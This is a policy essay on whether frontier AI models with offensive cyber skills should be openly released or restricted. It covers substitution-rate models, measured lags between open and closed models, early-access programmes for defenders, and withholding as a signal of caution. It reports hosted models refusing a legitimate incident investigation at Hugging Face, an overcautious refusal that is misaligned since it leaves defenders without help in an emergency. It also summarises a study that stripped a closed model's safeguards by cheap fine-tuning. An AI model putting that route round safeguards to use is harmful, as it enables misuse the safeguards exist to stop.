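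The result also depends on how useful the model is to each group. The baseline sets this usefulness, q, at 1.10 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, release adds more for attackers at any date in the first seven months and more for defenders after that. A large enough difference in usefulness can outweigh the difference in speed. In Commey's example, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model, so release still adds more for attackers after a year.

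Low-skill attackers are a separate group in the model. Their rate is close to zero, so release gives them almost the full value of the capability at every date. Release gives slow defenders an advantage over fast, sophisticated attackers, but that result does not cover low-skill attackers.

### When release is better than control

To compare the policies, Commey has to put values on harm and benefit. The simplest version of the model assumes that harm rises in proportion to attackers' access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sophisticated attackers would do 100 units of harm if they had the AI model from the first day, and that release would bring everyone else a net benefit of 40 units, after subtracting low-skill misuse and any irreversible harm.

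If the sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute, release would leave society 60 units worse off. At the baseline rate of 0.95, however, they would have 73% of their discounted access even under restriction, so release adds only 27 units of harm and leaves society 13 units better off.

Release breaks even when restriction would prevent exactly 40 of the 100 units, meaning that attackers would do 60% of the harm anyway. If θ stands for that break-even share, the corresponding rate is

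λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

With θ = 0.6, this is 0.525 per year, or an average wait of 1.9 years. Broad release is better if attackers find substitutes faster than that, and controlled access is better if they take longer.

The threshold may not exist. If release also caused 50 more units of low-skill misuse, the net benefit of 40 would become a loss of 10, and release would be worse than control even if every sophisticated attacker already had an equivalent model. Irreversible harm can have the same effect. Commey subtracts a one-time amount from the value of open release for losses that persist because nobody can recall the weights. If that amount is large enough, no rate of substitution makes release worthwhile. If the net benefit were instead more than 100 units, release would be better even if attackers had no alternative.

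Commey's full model compares four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. It also assumes that a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate damage. Skilled users can strip safeguards out of published weights, but in the baseline the safeguards still deter 62% of low-skill misuse. They also make defenders' work 13% less effective.

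With the model's baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years gives the best result, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey advises against treating that length as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. The work is a preprint developed with the help of AI tools, and its parameters are illustrative rather than estimated from data.

Commey tested how much this matters by running the model with 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on the combinations Commey chose and are not probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey narrowed the ranges of the inputs, the share for controlled access fell to 7.7%. With wider ranges it rose to 32.3%,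 close to the 33.4% for open weights with safeguards.

Low-skill misuse affected the results more than substitution speed did. The share of combinations in which controlled access was best rose from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for low-skill misuse to 38.2% in the highest. It fell from 25.3% to 12.9% between the slowest and fastest quarters of the range for attackers' substitution speed. So a critic of restriction who proves that foreign intelligence services have substitutes has settled only part of the question, and perhaps the less important part.

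### How far open models trail closed ones

An open model that matches a closed one is the easiest substitute to measure. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested both kinds on cybersecurity tasks since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

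The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks that test particular skills, such as finding a flaw or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The longer figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one of them, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The simulated networks also have no defenders.

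Epoch AI, a research institute, measures general capability by combining many tests into one index. It found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Its earlier estimate was three months, so these figures show no sign that the general lag has been shrinking, unlike the lag in AISI's cybersecurity tests. The lag also varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

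An average lag may not apply to the models that developers most want to withhold. AISI says that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed. It also says that its lag figures do not predict when open models will match them. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder, K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with these tasks.

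Open models' lower prices also help attackers. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. The $1.19 figure exaggerates the saving, because V4-Pro did not get as far as Opus did. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. The same comparison between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 gave $15.17 and $6.12. AISI used advertised prices, although it ran the open models through other providers. The figures exclude an attacker's other costs, such as skilled staff.

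AISI's four-month lag is the time between two release dates. An attacker's wait can be shorter or longer, so the lag may not match the attackers' average wait in Commey's equations. If it did, their rate would be 3 per year, and restriction would prevent only about 10% of their discounted access, compared with 27% in the baseline.

The delay is shorter if the attacker steals the weights, buys access to the closed model through an intermediary, or can use an older open model instead. It is longer if the attacker has to find hardware, learn to run the new model and build tools around it. The attacker may also need a capability that no open model has yet. GLM-5.2's results suggest that a model can match Opus 4.6 at finding a flaw but still be unable to carry an attack through a whole network.

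The lag also cannot show that attackers wait less than defenders, because a new open model becomes available to both on the same day. It therefore adds the same amount to the rate at which each group obtains a substitute. Attackers are faster overall only if they have routes that defenders lack, such as theft, or if defenders face obstacles that attackers ignore. For example, a hospital may need legal advice, a budget and its security department's permission before it can install a foreign model. Commey's model also treats the two groups' waiting times as independent, which makes sense for theft but not for an open release that reaches both groups at once.

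The model requires data on when particular kinds of attackers and defenders first used an adequate AI model, and when defenders turned that access into working protection. Commey lists these among six quantities that nobody has measured.

### Defenders who cannot use the best models

A defender who has an account with a hosted model may still be unable to use it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team needed to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. According to the company's account, reported by Commey, the team first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands and code. Hugging Face attributed the refusals to safeguards that misclassified its investigation as an attack. The team then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines,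 which also kept sensitive evidence away from outside companies.

This account comes only from Hugging Face, which did not name the providers. Nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work or how long it takes to reverse a refusal. The incident does show that safeguards against attackers can also stop a defender during an emergency, and that a defender can turn to an open model instead. AISI rated the same model the most capable of cyberattacks among open models at the time of its tests, and criminals could download it just as easily.

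Hugging Face recommended that organisations keep a vetted model on their own machines for work that hosted models refuse, but it did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards. Commey suggests that providers could also offer an emergency mode for identified responders, with a separate workspace for each case and secure records for later review. Either arrangement would have helped Hugging Face without giving the same help to an anonymous attacker.

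Most countries cannot train advanced models. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites research which found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the processors that AI needs. Open weights let the other countries adapt a model on whatever hardware they have. Gomes expects that if developers withhold the weights and offer no supervised alternative, people will turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation. Governments could then know less about how people use AI, with no reduction in misuse.

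The evidence for this displacement is indirect. Gomes points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite US export controls, and to a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions they find burdensome. But an employee who uses a banned chatbot to write a report is not an attacker, and neither example shows that withholding a model's weights leads to more attacks.

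Gomes's doubts about the safety of closed models are better supported. In a 2024 study, Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API, by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. A developer that keeps its weights private but sells fine-tuning may therefore prevent less misuse than it expects, though it can still inspect customers' training data or stop offering the service.

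Gomes accepts that the properties that make open weights useful to poorer countries also let users remove their safeguards. Gomes proposes building controls into chips that could verify what the chips are running or limit unapproved uses. Weights could then circulate more safely, but existing chips would still lack these controls.

### Why a developer might still withhold

Supporters of restriction can accept that a well-funded intelligence service will find a substitute. Shevlane and Dafoe argue against judging a publication by its effect on the most capable attackers, because many others have less talent and computing power. A state agency may do more damage than one extortionist, but an open release can enable thousands of extortionists at once. Commey's results partly support this argument, because the case for controlled access depended more on low-skill misuse than on the speed of sophisticated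 attackers. How many people a release would newly enable is another of Commey's six unmeasured quantities.

A developer can also publish a withheld model later, but cannot withdraw a published one. This difference matters most when tests cannot establish that a model is safe. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately well-funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic released it anyway as a hosted model, which meant the company could still correct a mistake. But delay can also do irreversible harm, for example when a hospital suffers an attack because it lacked a good defensive model.

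Another reply is that AI may help attackers more than defenders. Attackers need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to protect everything. Zhang adds that defenders may be unable to trust an unreliable AI tool with the systems that attackers are most likely to target. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term. If those experts are right, giving both sides the same model would increase harm even where it narrowed the gap in access. In Commey's linear model, this is the case where a unit of capability enables attackers to do more harm than it enables defenders to prevent.

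Finally, a short delay may be worth more than the formula for discounted access suggests. Four months is a small part of the total at a discount rate of 0.35, but the formula leaves out what defenders do in that time. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders who have the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. If defenders repair the most important flaws in those four months, the tools will be much less useful to attackers when they get them. The value of the delay then depends on which defenders have the closed model and how quickly their repairs reach everyone else.

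## Early access for selected defenders

Software companies have dealt with a smaller version of this problem for decades. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program can tell its maker, who needs time to write a patch. Telling the public as well lets users take precautions, but it also informs attackers. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long a coordinator should keep a flaw secret while the maker works on the patch. The best deadline in the model lies between immediate publication, which exposes users before a patch exists, and permanent secrecy, which gives the maker little reason to hurry. The industry's convention is now to give makers 90 days before disclosing a flaw.

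A defender-first window applies the same idea to a whole model instead of a single flaw. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is making it less effective to keep flaws secret. Secrecy helps only until attackers find the flaw themselves, and they can now use AI agents to do that cheaply. Attackers can also study a patch to learn what it repairs, and the time they need to turn that into a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. If secrecy gains defenders less time, they need another advantage, such as a better model than the attackers have.

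### The chance of finishing in time

Early access protects a defender only if the defender finishes the work before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability of this as

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here μ is the rate at which a selected defender turns access into working protection, which takes 1/μ years on average. The attackers' rate of finding a substitute is λ, as before, and τ is the length of the window in years. The fraction is the probability that the defender would finish before the attackers if the window never closed. The bracketed term is the probability that at least one of them finishes before it closes. The times they take are random and independent, as in the earlier equations.

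In Commey's baseline, μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95, so defenders need almost five months on average and attackers a little over a year. Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. In a window of that length, the probability that defenders finish first is 2.5/3.45 × (1 − exp(−1.15)), or about 0.50. Attackers finish first in about 19% of cases, and neither side finishes in just under a third.

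A long window can be worth much less than this. If μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year window then gives a probability of 0.5/4.5 × (1 − exp(−4.5)), or about 0.11. Never releasing the model to the public would barely raise this probability, because its upper limit is 0.5/4.5, which is also about 0.11.

Speeding up defenders can help more than lengthening the window. In the baseline, doubling the window to eight months raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.65, while doubling the defenders' speed within the original four months raises it to 0.72. Commey recommends tying early access to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, because reaching a set date does not show that anyone is safer.

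The result is sensitive to the attackers' speed. If they waited four months on average, the shortest lag AISI found between closed and open models, the baseline probability would fall from 0.50 to 0.38. The formula describes a single typical defender whose repairs work. It leaves out both the possibility that a selected defender leaks the model and the protection that other defenders get from substitutes.

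### Choosing the length of the window

Landolt and colleagues treat early access as one of a developer's options in a game with one defender and one attacker. The developer can release a new model to both at once, withhold it from both, or give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker. The defender and attacker then compete over up to three software flaws for 48 one-week rounds.

In each round, the defender and the attacker each attempt one step. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually, and all of them have it after nine weeks. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, and can then attack unpatched machines every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can work backwards from it instead. Shipping always succeeds, and a better model makes every other step more likely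 to succeed. The developer wants to limit the damage and the defender's costs, but also loses something for every week it delays the public release.

Nobody has measured these probabilities, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 estimate them from test results while role-playing five security experts. GPT-5.1 estimated the weekly chance of writing a working exploit at 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 26% with Mythos Preview, its successor in the study. The chance of writing a patch rose less, from 24% to 31%. Adding up the average time for each step gives the following comparison for a single flaw.

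| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker's average time to a working exploit | Defender's average time to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the model saves the attacker 4.6 weeks and the defender only 3.0, so the defender falls further behind. Giving the model to the defender alone puts the defender ahead on average. In the full game with two flaws, the best early-access window is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27.

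Landolt and colleagues also drew the probabilities at random from the range of the panel's estimates, for four pairs of successive models. Early access was the best policy in 80 to 95% of the draws, depending on the pair. Its best length is much less certain. Assuming one flaw instead of two shortens the best window for Mythos Preview from 24 weeks to 12, and real defenders face thousands of flaws. The length also depends on the cost of delay, for which there was no public data. They present their result as support for early access, not as a precise estimate of how long it should last.

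Landolt and colleagues' most important assumption is that the attacker has only the older model until the developer releases the new one. This is equivalent to setting λ to zero in Commey's formula during the early-access window. A rival's release or a theft in week 10 would end the defender's advantage, even if the developer had planned a later release. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work. They also include only one defender, so they cannot examine what happens to organisations that are not selected.

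### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

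On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It chose organisations where an attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, but the announcement did not specify these requirements.

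Press reports give very different figures for the size of the programme, mostly because they count different groups. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* counted 11 organisations, the number of launch partners excluding Anthropic, which includes itself in its own list of 12. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) mentioned only "a handful of major technology firms". In May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reported about 40 organisations with access, close to the number Anthropic had added to the launch partners. The launch partners and the added organisations together make up the "roughly 50" initial partners in Anthropic's later posts.

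In June 2026, some headlines gave the 150 new members as the total, including The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* and RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries*. Anthropic's figures add up to about 200 members. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported more than 200 companies and governments, which is consistent with Anthropic's rounded figures if they were slightly low.

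In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting the model. It wrote that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release theirs without safeguards, so defenders had limited time to prepare.

The early-access window closed in stages. On 9 June, Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. It blocked some high-risk cybersecurity requests and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, while Glasswing members could upgrade to the less restricted Mythos 5. The public could now use most of the model's capabilities, but Glasswing members kept their advantage in security work for as long as the blocks held. In the formula, τ therefore depends on when attackers can use the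 dangerous capability, which may be long after they can buy the product.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with a $10 million grant fund. In April, a week after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced it was expanding the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Individuals verify their identity on a website, and companies request team access through an OpenAI representative. Researchers who need the fewest restrictions can apply for an invitation-only tier.

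Members with higher levels of verification get more capable tools. In April, the top tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that answers security questions an ordinary model would refuse. It can also examine compiled programs for weaknesses without their source code, which helps with old software whose code is unavailable. In May, OpenAI offered approved defenders of critical infrastructure a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. The preview still blocked some tasks, such as stealing passwords and writing malicious software. Other members of the programme got a more restricted version of GPT-5.5.

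OpenAI's main argument is that developers should check who is asking instead of relying mainly on the model to refuse dangerous questions. It wants objective criteria for access, so defenders do not need a partnership with the company. According to The Next Web, the implicit criticism of Glasswing is that hospitals, local governments and small security firms need these tools too.

OpenAI gave wider access partly because its model was weaker. The Next Web described GPT-5.4-Cyber as less capable than Mythos at finding flaws, so OpenAI risked less by admitting the wrong person. By May, the difference had almost disappeared. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos in 3 of 10, too few attempts to show that either was better. OpenAI was still admitting far more users, though it reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for the top tier.

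Identity checks can't show what someone will do with the model, so OpenAI also relies on monitoring. Top-tier users may have to let it keep records of their work, which a team that protects classified systems might refuse. The records are also a risk, because anyone who stole them would learn which flaws researchers had found but not yet fixed.

A larger programme protects more organisations directly, but access could leak from more places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each member leaks the model to attackers at a rate of 0.001 per year. Fifty members add 0.05 to the attackers' rate in Commey's baseline, and a member's chance of achieving protection within four months stays at about 0.49. Five thousand members add 5, and the chance falls to 0.28. The large programme still protects about 1,400 members on average, compared with about 25 for the small one. The small programme does better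 only if its members' software protects far more people, which is how Anthropic justifies its choice of members. This calculation probably overstates the damage from a leak, because the developer can close a leaked account on a hosted model.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

The best evidence on whether early access leads to protection comes from Anthropic's update of 22 May, about six weeks after the launch. Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not publish the total number of flaws its partners had fixed.

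It gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of these, assessed by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
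| Reported flaws with a patch | 75 |

The 530 reports include some flaws that no expert had confirmed, because some maintainers asked to receive reports directly. About 14% of the 530 had a patch. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts flaws of every severity and gives a lower share of about 6%, or 97 patches for 1,596 reports across 281 projects. It also calculates that less than 1% of all discoveries had a patch. That figure is misleading because the total includes flaws in partners' own software, but the patch count covers only open-source projects and omits the partners' repairs.

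Outsiders have checked some of these claims. Six independent security firms assessed most of the 1,752 flaws, although they were working with Anthropic. AISI's tests support the claim that Mythos is good at attacking networks, but they don't show how many flaws defenders repaired. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier found it suspicious that so few flaws had patches and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust its figures without supporting details. Anthropic says publishing details of unpatched flaws would put users at risk. That is a good reason to wait, but until the details are public, outsiders can't check most of the partners' 10,000 findings.

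Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because many reports were still within the usual 90-day period, and that some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding work for people who were already overloaded.

AI can now find software flaws much faster than people can check and fix them. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a patch that does not break anything else. Maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

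According to Anthropic, a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks to patch on average. That figure probably covers only flaws that already have a patch, so the true average is likely to be longer. If installing the patch takes another nine weeks, as Landolt and colleagues assume, the two steps take 11 of the roughly 17 weeks in a four-month window, which leaves about six weeks for everything else, including finding and reporting the flaw.

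Companies can fix flaws faster in their own code because they do not have to report each one to a volunteer and wait for a reply. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. OpenAI says its scanning tool, Codex Security, has contributed to more than 3,000 repairs of serious flaws in open-source software. Neither figure measures how serious a threat these flaws posed or how many repairs would have happened anyway.

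Landolt and colleagues varied the inputs to their game and found that the chances of writing and testing a patch successfully had the most influence on attacks and the defender's welfare. A model that only finds more flaws would therefore help defenders less than one that also speeds up repairs. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos to write patches. Anthropic says it will shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them, and it is helping an open-source foundation assist maintainers with incoming reports. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks AI-assisted findings, ranks them by urgency and passes them to defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for repair times or harm prevented.

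Even a large number of patches may not make users safer. Landolt and colleagues cite Rescorla, who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software quality. The counts from Anthropic and OpenAI do not measure whether attackers have broken into fewer systems.

### Who gets in

Early access is also a commercial advantage. As Glasswing launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could test their security products with Mythos, while competitors outside the programme could not. According to Axios, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Security companies used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure, but they now also compete for access to models, and the developers decide who gets it. It is not yet clear whether members will find flaws that other companies can't find, or build products they can't match.

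Developers also benefit from selective access, because it lets them charge for a capability they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone. The Decoder points out that Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which protects customers against the kind of attack that Glasswing has publicised. This gives the company a financial interest in how people perceive the danger, though it does not make the danger less real.

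Smaller organisations benefit indirectly when members repair widely used software. The small town in the water-pump example would benefit from the manufacturer's repair, but the manufacturer will not search the town's own network for old passwords or badly configured machines. The town needs access to a good model to find these problems, or a security firm that has such access.

When Glasswing launched, all its members had their headquarters or legal home in the United States. IDM's *Glasswing ANZ Shut Out, But OpenAI Opens a Door* found no Australian or New Zealand organisation among them and suggested OpenAI's programme as a more realistic route for security professionals in those countries. The June expansion added NATO and the South Korean companies Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, according to RTTNews. BT became the first British company to join, according to Telecompaper's *BT becomes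 first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. Reports also named ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, although The Decoder understood that it was still negotiating terms.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, accepts that there are good reasons to give vetted experts more access than the public. But RUSI objects that each company sets its own access tiers without shared standards, and asks what an organisation can do if a developer refuses it access. Some researchers with access are unsure what kind they have been given. RUSI also expects restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

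Anthropic agrees that access needs to be much wider. It has written that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, about a thousand times the number of members it had in June. It says it is not admitting them all at once because it has to build safeguards that stop attackers without blocking legitimate work. Meanwhile, it argues, defenders can use public models to find many flaws, and it gives qualifying security teams the tools that Glasswing partners developed if they request them.

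Anthropic's access rules have since moved closer to OpenAI's. By November, organisations could apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's verification programmes. A small security firm no longer had to wait for an invitation, although Anthropic still decided whether it passed verification.

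## What withholding a model signals

Outsiders can see that Anthropic turned customers away by limiting access to Mythos, but they can't see why. A company that gives up sales for safety seems more trustworthy than one that only talks about safety. Withholding a model is a costly signal of caution if a careless developer in the same position would have found it too expensive to do the same.

### When withholding shows caution

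Imagine two developers, one cautious and one careless, whom outsiders can't tell apart. Either can release a new model or withhold it, and withholding earns a reputation for caution worth R. It also costs the developer the profit from release, minus whatever value the developer places on avoiding harm to other people. Withholding distinguishes the two only if

cautious developer's cost < R < careless developer's cost.

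If R is smaller than both costs, both developers release. If it is larger than both, both withhold, and outsiders learn nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that release would earn either developer $30 million and do $25 million of harm. The cautious developer counts 80% of the harm as its own loss (χ = 0.8 in Commey's terms), and the careless one counts 8%. Withholding then costs the cautious developer $10 million (30 − 20) and the careless one $28 million (30 − 2). If the reputation gained by withholding is worth $18 million, the cautious developer gains $8 million overall, while the careless one would lose $10 million and so releases.

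The table changes one fact at a time and keeps the value of the reputation at $18 million. All amounts are in millions of dollars, and a negative cost means withholding pays even without any gain in reputation.

| Situation | Profit lost by withholding | Cost to cautious developer | Cost to careless developer | Who withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 10 | 28 | Cautious only |
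| Publicity raises profit on other products by 12 | 18 | −2 | 16 | Both |
| The same chips can earn 15 running older models | 15 | −5 | 13 | Both |
| The model is so expensive that release would earn only 14 | 14 | −6 | 12 | Both |
| Release would do 400 of harm | 30 | −290 | −2 | Both |

Publicity, scarce computing capacity and high prices all reduce what a developer loses by withholding a model, and here each reduces it enough that the careless developer withholds too. The last row shows that if a model is dangerous enough, even a developer that expects to pay for only 8% of the harm will withhold it. Proof that a model was dangerous therefore shows that withholding it was sensible, but not that its developer is more careful than others.

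Outsiders can give a developer less credit for caution if they know it may have other reasons to withhold a model. For example, an observer might think a developer is equally likely to be cautious or careless, and that there is a 40% chance it is short of chips. A cautious developer would withhold the model either way, but a careless one would do so only if it were short of chips. If the developer withholds the model, the observer's confidence that it is cautious should rise from 50% to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71%. If the observer saw no chance of a shortage, that confidence should rise to 100%.

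*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" to mean how easily someone can send a signal without performing the action behind it. A developer can't easily pretend to withhold a product, because customers know whether they can buy it, but it can much more easily pretend that withholding the product was a sacrifice.

### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for CSET, Georgetown University's security research centre, describes four ways governments and companies can make their intentions believable. The idea comes from the study of international relations, where states try to reassure or deter each other.

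A developer ties its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break, such as a promise not to release any model that passes a certain danger threshold. The developer gives up nothing until such a model exists, so the promise convinces people only if they expect to notice and punish a violation.

Sunk costs are paid at the start and can't be recovered, such as the cost of building a testing facility. Instalment costs come later and continue for as long as the commitment lasts. CSET's examples include continued verification of AI systems and accounting for the use of chips in data centres. Reducible costs also come at the start, but the developer can earn them back. For instance, it might invest in models whose workings people can understand and later sell them to customers who value that.

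Withholding a finished model mainly creates instalment costs, because the developer loses revenue every month until it chooses to end the restriction. A long restriction is therefore more informative than an announcement, if customers would still have bought the model. If a reputation for safety later wins the developer customers, it recovers some of the lost revenue, and withholding starts to look like an investment.

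### Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and released it in March 2023. That month, the company explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had chosen to use the model for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It did not want to speed up AI progress, so it generally did not publish its research on improving capabilities and was careful about demonstrations. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

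Amodei has since given further reasons for the delay. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded a couple of months after DeepSeek released R1, he said that Anthropic had delayed Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to start a race. Almost a year passed between training and release, so the six months presumably exclude the time an ordinary launch would have taken. According to NDTV, Amodei later said on a podcast that an early release could have pushed other companies to launch models without proper safety checks.

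Nobody has published an estimate of how much business Anthropic lost by delaying Claude's release. Amodei says the delay lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. ChatGPT's success after November 2022 shows how large the market was, but Claude might not have captured it, because Anthropic was less than two years old and would have needed the computing power and staff to serve millions of people.

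Hardly anyone outside the company could have noticed the delay at the time, because Anthropic had not announced a model. In the condition above, R was therefore close to zero. A developer that cared only about its reputation would have had no reason to delay, so a secret delay is in one way better evidence of sincerity than a public one. But outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of a secret delay, and Anthropic gave its account when it had a product to sell.

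Imbrie and colleagues brought Anthropic's delay to wider attention later in 2023. They classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost and argued that Anthropic aimed to encourage responsible norms in the industry, not to win a larger market share later. Outsiders can't observe that aim, only the lost sales. The paper contrasted the delay with the detailed safety document that OpenAI had published alongside GPT-4. It argued that the rush to release ChatGPT had overshadowed the document's message. Toner, a co-author, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman reportedly objected to the comparison.

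There is little sign that Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude restrained rivals. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during the delay, and rivals did not know about the delay, so they could not follow Anthropic's example. Some observers have speculated that OpenAI hurried because its staff had heard how good Claude was, but nobody has confirmed this. Once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic could no longer avoid a race by waiting, and it released Claude within four months.

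Amodei says Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities, had more influence. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies adopted their own policies within a few months. If he is right, the published policy influenced rivals more than a private delay did, perhaps because they could read and copy it.

The delay also led some observers to conclude that Anthropic would stay close to the leading models but never release the most capable one. *Core views* contains no such commitment, and by November 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was leading an independent ranking.

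### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from general release but published a system card, a long report on the model's tests. Anthropic wrote there that it had made this decision because of the model's "large increase in capabilities".

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepted this explanation. In *Claude Mythos The System Card*, he argues that Mythos posed a specific danger, whereas OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 out of general caution. He thinks a public release of Mythos would have given anyone with a credit card previously unknown ways to break into every major operating system and browser.

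Others thought Anthropic lacked the resources to serve the model. On the day of the announcement, Pouladian (2026) argued in *The Compute Confession* that the real constraint was hardware. The technology analyst Ben Thompson described the economics in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. When capacity is scarce, the main loss from serving one customer is whatever else the same chips could have done, as in the third row of the table.

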